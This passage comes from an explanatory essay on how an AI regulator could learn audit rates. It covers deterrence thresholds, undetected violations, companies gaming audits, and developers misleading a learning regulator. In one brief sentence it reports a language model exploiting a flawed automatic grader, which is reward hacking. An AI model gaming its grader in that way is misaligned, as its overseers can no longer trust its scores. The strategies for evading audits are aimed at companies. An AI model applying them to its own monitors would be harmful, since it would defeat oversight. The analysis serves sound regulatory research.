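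Even three violations cost about $145 million in regret, while staying at 0.5 costs only $0.1 million a round. Regret grows as it does in pricing, but the stakes are higher. A failed sale costs the shop at most the price of a song, while a violation costs the regulator about 120 times what it spends on audits at the threshold.

A few frontier developers with different costs would be more like a shop whose customers have only a few possible valuations. For K valuations, *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) proves that no method can guarantee regret below the order of √(KT), even if the seller knows the K valuations in advance. For any particular demand curve, its algorithm has much lower regret in the long run, growing only slightly faster than log T. But part of the bound grows with the inverse square of the share of customers who hold the rarest valuation, which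 is a factor of 10,000 if that share is 1%.

Research on contracts has reached similar results. An employer that doesn't know how costly a task is can offer different payments and see whether they are enough. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* shows that learning the best share of revenue to offer is equivalent to learning a price. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) is the closest parallel to a developer that either complies or skips. Its worker has two actions and a type described by one private number, and regret is again of order T^(2/3). The paper calls its results surprising because learning in general Stackelberg games can take exponentially many rounds.

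In all these problems, the payoff can jump up as the leader becomes more generous or more vigilant, but it can fall only gradually. *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (2025) calls such payoffs "one-sided Lipschitz". In the audit game, raising the audit probability lowers the regulator's payoff by at most k times the increase, so rounding the probability up can lower it only slightly.

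### When the auditor knows what a lie is worth

Das and colleagues find that more auditing never makes people claiming benefits less honest. In their simplest example, half the claimants are entitled to a low benefit worth 1 and half to a high benefit worth 2. A claimant caught making a false high claim loses 4. If the agency audits high claims with probability p, a false high claim is worth 2 − 4p on average, compared with 1 for an honest low claim. Low claimants therefore lie when p is below 1/4 and tell the truth when it is above. The agency's payoff rises from 1/4 to almost 15/8 as the audit rate crosses this threshold.

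With more types, each possible lie is worth its payment minus the expected penalty, and any claimant who lies chooses the most valuable lie. More auditing can only make lies less valuable, so it never leads an honest claimant to lie.

Das and colleagues then let the mix of types be unknown and change from round to round. For a population of size n with m types, their algorithm has regret of order n√(T m² log m) after T rounds. The regret grows more slowly than T^(2/3) because the agency can calculate beforehand which policies might be best. With ten types there are about a hundred candidates, and the agency runs Exp3 on those instead of a grid that gets finer as T grows.

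The calculation requires the agency to know the number of claimants and types, what each kind of report is worth to it, the payments, the penalties and the cost of an audit. That is reasonable for a benefits agency, because the gain from a false claim is money the agency pays out. An AI regulator doesn't pay the developer for skipping a test, so it has no comparable record of what the developer gains. The algorithm handles uncertainty about how common each type is, but the regulator's main uncertainty is about c.

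### When more auditing makes things worse

Audits that wrongly accuse compliant developers weaken deterrence. Suppose an audit of a developer that did its tests finds a violation 10% of the time. With a penalty of $20 million, each audit then costs a compliant developer $2 million on average. The threshold in the running example rises from 0.4 to

4/((0.5 − 0.1) × 20) = 0.5.

More auditing still brings more compliance when audits sometimes accuse compliant developers, but if audits were as likely to accuse a compliant developer as to catch a violator, no audit rate would deter anyone. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add that honest applicants stop applying once frequent audits expose them to enough false accusations. A developer might similarly withdraw a safe product, so an audit rate of 1 isn't always a harmless fallback.

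A developer with several obligations can also respond to more auditing of one by violating another that the regulator audits less. Take the earlier developer that saves $4 million by skipping its tests and $3 million by skipping its security work. If the regulator audits the tests at a rate of 0.25 and the security work at 0.2, the developer gains more from skipping the tests. If the regulator raises the audit rate for tests to 0.35, the developer skips the security work instead. If a skipped test does $50 million of harm and skipped security work does $200 million, the extra auditing increases the regulator's loss from about $49 million a round to about $200 million.

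Full compliance is still monotone in this example, meaning that a developer that meets both obligations under one policy also meets them when both audit rates are higher. But if the regulator hasn't deterred a developer, more auditing can change which rule it breaks. A fixed audit team may also be unable to raise both rates. In the game behind the impossibility result, the three audit probabilities had to add up to 1, so raising one always meant lowering another, and the regulator could not round them all up.

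The burden of safety can also shift between companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The first company chooses a level of safety, the specialist can raise it, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

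In their main example, the final safety level without regulation is 0.5. If the companies split the revenue equally, the general-purpose developer provides the first 0.25 and the specialist adds the rest. If a regulator then requires the specialist to reach 0.49, just below the unregulated level, the general-purpose developer knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall, so it contributes nothing. The specialist raises safety from 0 to 0.49 and stops there. The general-purpose developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005.

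Everyone obeys the rule, so a regulator that only counted violations would find none, even though the product is less safe than it was before. The loss is small in this example, but Laufer and colleagues prove that, for costs of this form, some weak rule on the specialist alone reduces safety however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some. A rule at or above the unregulated level can't have this effect.

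Rules for both companies can work much better. If the general-purpose developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles to 1, and with an equal split each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each was willing to do more if it could rely on the other to do the same. The model covers minimum safety standards, not audit rates, so it doesn't show that auditing specialists would backfire, but it does suggest that a regulator shouldn't judge an audit policy only by whether the audited companies comply. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, so this danger would arise mainly from separate, weaker rules for the companies that adapt them.

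### Many unknown types and violations that move

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti come closest to a general result for several obligations. Their method works for any mixture of unknown types, even if violators can switch between m kinds of false claim. The regret is then of order

m × T^((m+1)/(m+2)),

apart from a logarithmic factor. This is T^(3/4) for two kinds of claim and T^(4/5) for three. Ignoring constants, the average regret falls to 1% of the largest possible loss after a million rounds with one kind of claim, 100 million with two and 10 billion with three.

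The result depends on two conditions that an AI regulator may not meet. First, for a given applicant, every false claim that the firm fails to deter must do the firm the same harm, whatever the kind. Rounding the audit rates up may then lead the applicant to switch to a different false claim, but the switch does no extra harm. This condition fails if stolen weights are worse than a missing test. It can also fail if the regulator gets credit for catching violations, because a developer might switch to violating an obligation where audits are less likely to catch it.

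Second, the firm must be able to buy as many audits as it wants at a fixed price. With a strict limit on audits, even a firm that knows every type may find it hard to calculate the best policy. Deterring an applicant is worthwhile only if the firm covers every false claim that would tempt that applicant. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that choosing the best combination of claims to cover is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for large cases unless P = NP. This matters less for AI, because a law with three or four main obligations leaves few combinations to check.

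Das and colleagues account for people switching to a different lie when one is audited more. Their policies choose audit rates that make several lies equally unattractive. For instance, if two lies pay 2 and 3 and carry penalties of 4 and 5, audit rates of 0.25 and 0.4 reduce the expected payoff of each to 1. The agency can calculate these rates only because it knows the payments and penalties. Personnat and colleagues also allow followers to switch between actions, but they too assume that the leader knows every type's payoffs.

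None of these results settles the case of an AI regulator with a fixed audit team, unknown compliance costs and obligations that differ in importance. Bollini and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't either, because two of its three types have preferences that ordinary compliance costs wouldn't produce. A developer with ordinary costs complies with any rule that the regulator audits at or above the developer's threshold for that rule. A skipped test therefore shows that this developer needed a higher audit rate for tests. The game in the impossibility proof lacks this kind of clue. It remains open whether such clues are enough when many types respond to the same policy.

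## Violations the regulator does not see

The learning methods described so far assume that the regulator finds out about every skipped test. The equivalent assumption is reasonable in a security game, because the defender knows afterwards which target the attacker chose. But a regulator finds out about a skipped test only if it leads to an incident, an employee reports it, or an audit of that release detects it.

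In the running example, the audit rate is 0.4 and the detection rate is 0.5, so the regulator catches one violation in five. In the other four cases, the regulator either did not audit or audited and found nothing, and it would have the same record if the developer had done its tests.

### Clean records at low audit rates

Bisection needed only one round at each audit rate when the regulator saw every response, but it can need many when the regulator misses some violations. At a rate of 0.25, the developer with a threshold of 0.4 always skips its tests, but the regulator catches it in only one round in eight. The earlier search included four rates at which this developer skipped its tests. If the regulator stayed at each of those rates until it caught a violation, the developer would commit about 23 violations on average instead of four, and the regulator's loss in those rounds would rise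 from $194 million to about $1.1 billion.

The regulator also has to decide how long to wait for a finding, because a developer that complies never produces one. The table gives the number of rounds needed for a 95% chance of catching a developer that skips its tests every time, with d = 0.5.

| Audit rate | Chance of catching the developer in one round | Rounds needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
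| 0.5 | 25% | 11 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 23 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 598 |

The cheapest policies are therefore the hardest to evaluate. At a rate of 0.1, 59 rounds of violations would cost the regulator about $2.9 billion. Stopping early is also risky, because a regulator that waited only five rounds at 0.25 would catch nothing about half the time. It would then conclude that the threshold was below 0.25 and continue its search at lower rates, where it would find violations even less often.

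A regulator can correct for the violations it misses by counting each finding as 1/(pd) violations, but only if it knows d. If d is 0.5, a finding counts as five violations at an audit rate of 0.4 and as 200 at a rate of 0.01. The estimate is right on average, but at low audit rates a single finding changes it a lot. The grid method of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti would need a correction of this kind because their firm, unlike the regulator, can tell from its payoff in each round whether it deterred the applicant.

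### Ten findings in a hundred audits

Suppose the regulator audits 100 randomly chosen releases and finds ten violations. All it has learned is that the violation rate multiplied by the detection rate is about 0.1. Many combinations fit:

| Violation rate | Detection rate | Findings | Violations the audits missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 10 | 40 |
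| 100% | 0.1 | 10 | 90 |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. More data of the same kind doesn't solve it. With 1,000 findings in 10,000 audits, the regulator could estimate the product more precisely, but the same four rows would still fit the data.

The regulator should respond very differently in each case. If the violation rate is 10% and audits never fail, it can trust a clean audit. If the violation rate is 50% and d is 0.2, then 40 of the 90 releases with clean audits involved a violation, and better audits are probably the priority. Trends are ambiguous too, since a fall from ten findings to five could mean that deterrence is working or that developers have become better at hiding violations.

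Regulators are unlikely to detect every violation by AI developers. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that some faults in general-purpose models had escaped red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers did most of that testing, with full access to their own models.

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) proves a related result about machine learning systems that can pay to check whether they succeeded. It considers two worlds that look identical to the learner unless it checks, where any policy that succeeds in one fails in the other. If the best policy for each world earns 0.9 there, on a scale from 0 to 1, a learner that never checks will fall short of that by 0.4 or more at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the explanations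 in the table, because they aren't exact opposites like this, but the regulator also needs evidence that would come out differently under each explanation.

In theory, the regulator could get such evidence by auditing very rarely. If every developer skips its tests when audits are rare, the share of audits that find a violation equals d. But at an audit rate of 1%, a hundred audits would take 10,000 rounds, with a violation in each round. Some developers would also run the tests for their own reasons, which would make d look lower than it is.

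An agency that tries to spend its budget efficiently may collect no data where it most needs them, on the violations it is worst at finding. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. In this analysis, the auditor's best level of inspection is zero when violations are hard enough to detect. The best level rises once detection becomes realistic, then falls again when violations are so easy to spot that a light inspection is enough.

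### Learning from one-sided feedback

Computer scientists study a simple version of this problem called "apple tasting", which Helmbold and colleagues introduced in 2000. An orchard has to either sell or taste each apple. It loses 1 if it sells a rotten apple, and also if it tastes a good one, because it can no longer sell that apple. It learns whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it, much as a regulator discovers a violation only by auditing.

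Apple tasting is an example of partial monitoring, a framework for repeated decisions in which the learner sees some signal after each action but may not see the loss. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) showed that when there are two possible outcomes, such as good or rotten, almost every game falls into one of four classes. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves the same for a wider family of games. The descriptions of how much loss the learner must accept to get information follow *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023).

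| Class | Regret after T rounds | Cost of useful information | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | The learner needs none | One action is always best |
| Easy | About √T | Low | Apple tasting |
| Hard | About T^(2/3) | High | Paying for the right answer when sorting spam |
| Hopeless | Proportional to T | No action provides it | Two actions that give the same signal whatever happens |

Apple tasting is easy because tasting is the better action when most apples are rotten. When it is unclear which action is better, the two must have about the same expected loss, so tasting to learn more adds little loss. In the spam example, a program has to label each email as spam or legitimate and can ask the user for the answer. Asking carries the same loss as a mistake, so the only reason to ask is to learn. If the program asks n times, its estimate is off by about 1/√n, and acting on that estimate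 adds a loss of about T/√n over T rounds. The total loss, n + T/√n, is smallest when n is about T^(2/3).

If the regulator knows d, choosing which releases to audit resembles apple tasting, since the regulator can learn from an audit that was nearly worth doing anyway and lose little by doing it. Measuring d is more like paying for answers, because checking an auditor's work costs money and may catch few extra violations. If the regulator can't measure d at all, its problem may be hopeless in this technical sense. The comparison is rough, because Antos and colleagues assume an opponent that can't see the learner's actions, while developers respond to the audit rate.

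*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that look for a rule to predict which apples are rotten. Its results suggest how much a regulator loses by seeing only what it audits. Suppose exactly one of a very large number of kinds of release always involves a violation. A regulator that heard about every violation could wait for the first one and then audit only that kind, making only one mistake. If it saw only the violations it audited, it would learn nothing by waiting and would have to audit releases that were probably fine. No method could then keep the expected number of mistakes over T releases below the order of √T.

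A regulator that can't tell whether the developer it is watching would have broken the rules can still learn well if it receives reports about all the others. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) describes a police officer who chooses one of K places to stand each day. Criminals who see the officer run away, so the officer never knows whether a crime would have happened there, but receives a full report of crimes everywhere else. The officer's regret over T days still grows only like √T, as it would with complete information. An AI regulator may not receive such full reports, because a skipped safety test, unlike a burglary, often has no victim who could report it.

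The people under scrutiny may also adapt. Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023), in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, study a lender that sees whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, while applicants adjust their applications to win approval. One of their algorithms, whose regret grows like T^(2/3), accepts everyone for a fixed period, so that nobody gains by adjusting an application during that time. If a regulator likewise audited every developer for a fixed period, any developer that audits can deter would comply throughout, and the regulator would learn little about how it behaves when audits are less frequent.

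### Measuring the detection rate

Random audits solve part of the problem. Suppose 20 of 100 releases look suspicious, and half of those 20 involve violations, as do 5% of the other 80, for a total of 14 violations. If an audit detects a violation with probability d = 0.5, an agency that audits only suspicious releases will find violations in about 25% of its audits and learn little about the other 80 releases. Audits of randomly chosen releases would find violations about 7% of the time, which is the true rate of 14% multiplied by d. The agency can still concentrate on suspicious cases, as long as every release has some known chance of an audit. If it audits half of the suspicious releases and a tenth of the rest, it counts each finding as two in the first group and ten in the second.

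The regulator could separate the violation rate from the detection rate, d, by planting violations. It might give auditors the records of 20 test programmes from which it had secretly removed a required test, or models with a dangerous capability that it had hidden. If the auditors catch 12 of the 20, d is about 0.6, and ten findings in 100 audits imply a violation rate of about 17%. With only 20 planted cases, d could plausibly be from 0.4 to 0.8, which puts the violation rate between about 12% and 25%. Planted violations may also be easier to find than ones a developer has worked hard to hide. The regulator would then overestimate d and underestimate the number of violations.

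A small number of very thorough checks could serve the same purpose. In one of Wang's experiments, a language model trained on arithmetic with a flawed automatic grader learned to exploit the grader, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 32%. Checking 5% of its responses against the true answers brought accuracy to 98%, the same as checking all of them. An agency could follow a few randomly chosen ordinary audits with much deeper ones to see what the first audits missed. This works only if the deep audits miss very little.

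The third remedy is to have two auditors examine the same releases without consulting each other. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by marking those they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose auditor A finds 12 violations and auditor B finds 10, with 6 in common. A found 6 of B's 10, so A's detection rate is about 0.6. B found 6 of A's 12, so B's is about 0.5. If A's 12 findings are 60% of all violations, there are about

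12/0.6 = 12 × 10/6 = 20

violations in total. Together the auditors found 16 different ones, so they both missed about four. If they examined 100 releases and no release had more than one violation, the violation rate is about 20%.

The calculation assumes that the auditors' findings are independent, meaning that A is no more likely to find a violation that B found than one that B missed. This could easily be false, because auditors who use the same methods, or rely on the same documents from the developer, are likely to miss the same violations. Suppose there are 40 violations, of which 20 are too well hidden for either auditor to find. The auditors could still report 12 and 10 findings with 6 in common, and the regulator would still estimate 20 violations. The auditors' true detection rates would be 0.3 and 0.25.

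If the auditors divide the work between them, their findings overlap less, and the regulator instead overestimates the number of violations. False accusations have the same effect, because two auditors will rarely make the same mistake. The estimate is also unreliable when the counts are small, as they would be with only a handful of frontier developers. If the auditors had 5 findings in common instead of 6, the estimate would be 24 violations, and with 7 it would be about 17.

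### Companies that exploit gaps in the audit

All three remedies become harder if companies adapt to how the auditor works. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a fairness score between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, with settings based on published audits of content moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act. In an audited round, the auditor learns the true score and flags the report if the reported score differs from it by more than chance can explain. The company also chooses whether to base its report on 1,000 people or 100. For a score near 0.5, the auditor tolerates a difference of 0.031 with the larger sample and 0.098 with the smaller one.

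The simulated company has five strategies. Under "Drift" it adds 0.05 to every score. Under "Attrition" it adds 0.05 and cuts the sample to 100 people when the true score is poor. Under "OffAuditDrift" it adds 0.05 only in rounds without an audit. Under "Delay" it reports the score from two rounds earlier, and under "Cherry-pick" it reports the highest of five noisy estimates. The table shows the average number of rounds before each of five audit policies detects each of the first three strategies.

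| Audit policy | Drift | Attrition | OffAuditDrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single audit | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, which the company knows in advance | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Never |
| Every fourth round, then every round after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never | Never |

Audits every third round caught Cherry-pick after 2.7 rounds on average and Delay after 6.4. A stricter standard of proof, which allows for the chance of a false alarm in each of several audits, raised the figure for Cherry-pick to 4.2 rounds.

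Attrition works because the smaller sample widens the margin of error enough to hide the exaggeration. Auditing every round wouldn't help, but requiring a minimum sample size does. Attrition also leaves most people out of the report. Burnat and Davidson measure harm as the size of the misreport multiplied by the number of people it affects. With audits every third round, harm to people the report covers but no audit checks is 400 under Drift and 39 under Attrition. Harm to people the report leaves out is 0 under Drift and 534 under Attrition.

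OffAuditDrift defeats every policy because the company knows which rounds the auditor has scheduled. The simulation gives it this knowledge even when the auditor picks the rounds at random. Burnat and Davidson expect that secret draws would remove this advantage, though they did not test it. A simple calculation supports them. When the company knows which four of the 12 rounds will be audited, it exaggerates in the other eight. If the auditor instead drew the four rounds in secret, a company that exaggerated in eight would have only a 1 in 495 chance of escaping detection. The regulator should therefore announce the audit rate but keep the draws secret, as the audit game assumes.

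A developer can also choose which harms to reduce based on how likely each is to be detected. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study an auditor that sees only statistics protected by differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published figures reveal very little about any individual. A fixed "privacy budget" limits how much information the auditor can extract in total, so a more accurate figure for one harm means a noisier figure for another. The auditor announces how it will divide this budget and its capacity for follow-up investigations, and the developer then puts more effort into reducing the harms that the audit shows most clearly.

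In the paper's worked example, a system causes three harms of equal size, but society cares three times as much about the first. If the auditor treats all three equally, the developer reduces each from 1 to about 0.84. If the auditor devotes 60% of its follow-up capacity and 80% of the privacy budget to the first harm, the developer reduces that one to 0.69 and each of the others to 0.95. Total harm rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59, but it falls from 4.19 to 3.97 when the first harm is given triple weight.

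Burnat and Davidson propose an algorithm that anticipates the developer's response. They score each policy by the harm that remains, giving more weight to harms that matter more and to those the audit shows less clearly. In simulations, the algorithm improves this score over an equal split by 5–14% when all harms matter equally and by 20–44% when some matter more. The improvement is small when the privacy budget is very tight. Their proof that the developer's response makes the score worse covers only a symmetrical case with two statistics. Nobody has yet tested whether real developers behave this way.

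### What developers learn from missed audits

Developers watch the audit record too. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can do the job. A constrained inspector audits at a low fixed rate. A functioning inspector can audit more often by making an effort, though it doesn't always succeed. Each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that its inspector is constrained. After enough of these periods, the firm violates even if the inspector is functioning and trying as hard as it can, which Lukyanov calls a capacity trap.

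In his numerical example, a constrained inspector audits with probability 0.02, and a functioning inspector trying its hardest audits with probability 0.8. The firm initially considers both types equally likely, so if it assumes that a functioning inspector always tries its hardest, it expects an audit with probability 0.41. With this example's payoffs, a probability of 0.22 is enough to deter a myopic firm. The firm's estimate of the audit probability falls to 0.15 after one period without an audit and to 0.05 after two. An audit in the third period that found nothing would raise the estimate to 0.51, because constrained inspectors rarely audit.

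A patient firm may comply for longer, since in this model being caught ends its business with the inspector and all its future profits. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits still leads to a violation if the inspector isn't already too confident that the firm is honest. In his example, if both sides value the next period at 90% of the current one, 575 missed audits in a row are enough to guarantee a violation. The proof is cautious, so violations could begin much sooner.

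A verifiable commitment would prevent this kind of learning. If developers could confirm that the audit rate was 0.4, they would have no reason to revise their estimate after four rounds without an audit, which happens 13% of the time by chance. An agency that can't offer such proof could at least publish every audit it completes, including those that find no violations, because a list of penalties alone would leave out most of the evidence that the agency is auditing.

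Lukyanov also finds that a steadier inspectorate is better at maintaining deterrence. If the constrained inspector in his example audits with probability 0.12 instead of 0.02, and the functioning one with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, the firm's initial estimate of the chance of an audit is still 0.41. But after one missed audit it falls only to 0.27, still enough to deter a myopic firm. For an AI regulator with a small staff, it may therefore be worth giving up some audits in good years to guarantee a minimum number in bad ones.

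## Developers who respond in order to mislead the regulator

The learning methods described so far take each response at face value, which works if the developer is myopic. A patient developer that expects to face the same regulator for years may accept a loss now to get a lower audit rate later.

### Pretending that compliance is cheap

Suppose the regulator runs three rounds of bisection and then keeps to the lowest audit rate at which the developer complied. The developer's threshold is still 0.4. Complying costs it $4 million a round, and skipping its tests costs an average of $10 million times the audit rate. The table compares an honest developer, which gives its best response in each round, with a deceiver that has the same costs.

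| Round | Honest developer | Cost ($ million) | Deceiver | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies at 0.5 | 4 | Complies at 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | Skips at 0.25 | 2.5 | Complies at 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | Skips at 0.375 | 3.75 | Complies at 0.125 | 4 |
| Each later round | Complies at 0.5 | 4 | Skips at 0.125 | 1.25 |

During the search, the deceiver pays $12 million and the honest developer pays $10.25 million, so the deception costs $1.75 million. The deceiver then saves $2.75 million a round, which more than covers that cost in the first round after the search. The regulator loses $49.5 million a round instead of $0.5 million. If the low rate lasts, the deception is profitable for any developer that values each round at more than about 53% of the one before.

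At an audit rate of 0.125 and a detection rate of 0.5, the regulator catches only one violation in 16. The deceptive developer would therefore commit 16 violations on average before the regulator caught it, saving $44 million and costing the regulator about $790 million. Until then it would appear to comply fully, and during the search it would in fact have done all its tests. A regulator that saw every skipped test would notice the change in behavior at once and could raise the audit rate, unless it had promised not to.

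### Pretending that compliance is unaffordable

A developer can also pretend that no audit rate would deter it. It skips its tests at audit rates of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and finally 1. These four rounds cost it $31.25 million on average, $17 million more than an honest developer would pay. If the regulator then decides that audits are pointless and stops them, the developer saves $4 million a round and recovers the extra $17 million in five rounds.

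In the running example, the regulator wouldn't stop auditing, because auditing a violator is worth more to it than the audit costs. If it thought the developer couldn't be deterred, it would audit every round, and the developer would pay $10 million a round to keep up the pretence. As in the game without commitment, the regulator would stop only if catching a violation were worth less than $2 million to it. An agency that gets little credit for uncovering violations is therefore easier to fool this way.

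### How much a deceiver can gain

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows what a follower can achieve by picking a false set of payoffs and always behaving consistently with them. A follower that knows the leader's payoffs can bring about any combination of policy and response that gives the leader at least its maximin value, and no other. The maximin value is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does.

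The follower chooses the combination of policy and response it likes best, then invents payoffs that make this combination the leader's best choice. Under these payoffs, the follower would meet any policy that might have served the leader better with a response that hurts the leader. Birmpas and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding such payoffs.

One of their examples amounts to dividing a dollar. The leader proposes a split, and the follower can accept it or take an alternative worth 10 cents, in which case the leader gets nothing. An honest follower accepts 10 cents and the leader keeps 90. If the follower always behaves as though its alternative were worth 99 cents, the leader learns to offer 99 cents and keep one.

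The regulator does better in the running example. By auditing every round, it can limit its loss to $46 million even if the developer always skips its tests. The only outcomes in which the regulator loses no more than that are compliance at some audit rate and violation at an audit rate of 1. Neither is better for the developer than honest compliance, so the developer gains nothing by pretending permanently. The deceiver in the table gained only because it stopped behaving like a low-cost developer once the search was over.

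Now suppose the regulator gains nothing from catching the developer. Its maximin value is then a loss of $50 million, which is what it gets if it never audits and the developer always skips. By the theorem, the developer can bring about this outcome, which is the best possible one for the developer, by pretending forever that no audit would deter it.

The follower doesn't need to know the leader's payoffs at the start to deceive it well. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) study a follower that reports one false set of payoffs after another and watches how the leader's commitment changes. If the follower claims that it will always take a certain action, it learns which policy the leader prefers against that action. A developer that always skipped its tests would likewise find out whether the regulator responds by auditing constantly or by giving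 up. Chen and colleagues prove that the follower can find its best deception with a number of reports that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

The leader in their model treats every report as coming from a new follower, as an online platform might if one person opened many accounts. A frontier developer can't pose as a series of different companies, but it also has less to find out, because a regulator's statute, budget and past decisions reveal much of what the regulator wants. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that designing the best defence against such deception is NP-hard for a leader who knows that the follower may lie.

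### Why a seller can't profit from what it learns

The shop in the earlier pricing problem could also trust its customers' responses. Suppose instead that a seller offers the same patient buyer one item each round. The buyer's valuation never changes and is equally likely to be $8, $35 or $96. If the seller must charge the same price every round, the best price is $96, which the buyer accepts with probability 1/3, for an average of $32 a round.

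The seller would not do better by starting at $96 and cutting the price to $35 after a refusal, because a buyer who values the item at $96 would then refuse as well. Over ten rounds, this buyer gains nothing by accepting $96 every time, but gains $61 in each of nine rounds, or $549 in total, by refusing once and then paying $35.

If the buyer's valuation is fixed and the buyer cares about future rounds as much as the seller does, no pricing policy that reacts to the buyer's past choices earns more on average than the best fixed price, even though the seller can commit to its policy in advance. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) call this the No Learning Theorem in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*.

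The proof turns the whole series of rounds into a single sale. The seller asks the buyer for a valuation and works out how a buyer with that valuation would best respond to the pricing policy over all T rounds. The seller then picks one of those rounds at random and carries out its outcome. The buyer has no reason to lie, because reporting the true valuation leads the seller to use the responses that are best for the buyer. The expected revenue from this sale equals the original policy's average revenue per round. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no way of selling one item to one buyer earns more than the best fixed price, so the original policy can't earn more than that per round on average.

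According to Albert and colleagues, David Baron and David Besanko showed a version of this result for regulated firms in 1984. When a firm's private costs stay the same over two periods, the regulator does best to repeat the policy it would have chosen for a single period, even though the firm's behaviour in the first period has revealed something about its costs.

### Regulators that can't promise to ignore what they learn

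Baron and Besanko's regulator can commit itself for both periods. A regulator that can't will be tempted to use whatever it learns, so firms will hide more from it. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Albert and colleagues credit its analysis to Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole in 1985 and to Laffont and Tirole in 1988. In their example, a firm produces less than it could in the first period because a good result would bring a more demanding target in the second.

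Safety rules could have the same effect. Suppose a developer's tests cost it $2 million a year, and the regulator audits at a rate of 0.25, so skipping them would cost $2.5 million on average. If the developer complies, the regulator learns that testing is cheap. It may then require twice as many tests and raise the audit rate to 0.5, which is enough to enforce them, and the developer will then pay $4 million a year. Skipping the tests in the first year costs the developer an extra $0.5 million on average. But if this persuades the regulator that testing is expensive, so that it audits the existing tests more often instead of adding new ones, the developer saves $2 million in every later year.

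The "automatability triggers" described earlier, which would bring a rule into force once compliance became cheap enough, would build this incentive into the law. A regulator could remove the incentive by promising not to change the requirements for ten years, but developers would have little reason to believe the promise. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and by December 2026 Bauer-Kahan had proposed a much more demanding replacement.

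### Reacting slowly

A patient developer lies to get a better audit rate in later rounds, so the regulator can make lying less attractive by delaying those rounds. Suppose that in the example at the start of this section, the regulator finished its search but kept the audit rate at 0.5 for a while before acting on the result. Both developers would comply during the wait, so the deceiver would gain nothing until the wait ended. If the deceiver values each round at 90% of the one before, a wait of 25 rounds is enough to make this deception unprofitable. At 70% the wait is three rounds, and at 99% it is 502.

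Haghtalab and colleagues, whose CLINCH algorithm appeared earlier, turn this idea into a general method. They assume that the follower values each round at γ times the one before, where γ is less than 1. The lower value may reflect a preference for money now or a chance that the follower will have left the game. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), written T_γ, is roughly the number of future rounds that matter to the follower. If the leader ignores each response for

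D = T_γ × log(T_γ/ε)

rounds, rounded up, then everything the follower could gain from a lie is worth at most ε today. The follower may still lie when this costs it less than ε, so the leader also needs a learning method that tolerates small errors.

For a buyer with one fixed valuation, they use a cautious form of bisection. After each response, the seller keeps three quarters of the remaining range instead of half, in case the buyer lied about a price close to its valuation. Between experiments it posts a price that it already knows the buyer will accept. The regret over T rounds is at most of the order of

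log T + T_γ log T_γ.

Some dependence on patience is unavoidable, because earlier results imply that every method has regret of at least order log log T + T_γ. As γ approaches 1, T_γ grows without limit, which is consistent with the No Learning Theorem. Haghtalab and colleagues' positive results require the follower to be less patient than the leader.

A regulator could use the same procedure on the audit rate, staying at a safe high rate between experiments. For a developer with γ = 0.9, finding the threshold to within 0.01 would take 17 experiments and about 1,000 rounds, whereas ordinary bisection takes seven rounds against a myopic developer. Most of the 1,000 rounds would be safe, but few regulators could wait that long. With payoffs measured in units of $10 million, an ε of 0.01 is $0.1 million, enough to shift the developer's apparent threshold by 0.01. If a round lasts a year and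 γ is 0.9, a single delay is 70 years, which could be longer than the regulator exists. If the developer releases four models a year and discounts at the same yearly rate, the delay is 318 releases, or about 80 years. These delays are much longer than the 25 rounds in the example because the formula has to cover every possible deception.

The regulator also has to know γ to set the delay. If it doesn't know γ, Haghtalab and colleagues propose running several searches in parallel, with delays of 2, 4, 8 and more rounds. When the results conflict, the regulator relies on the slower searches, because the follower has less reason to lie in them.

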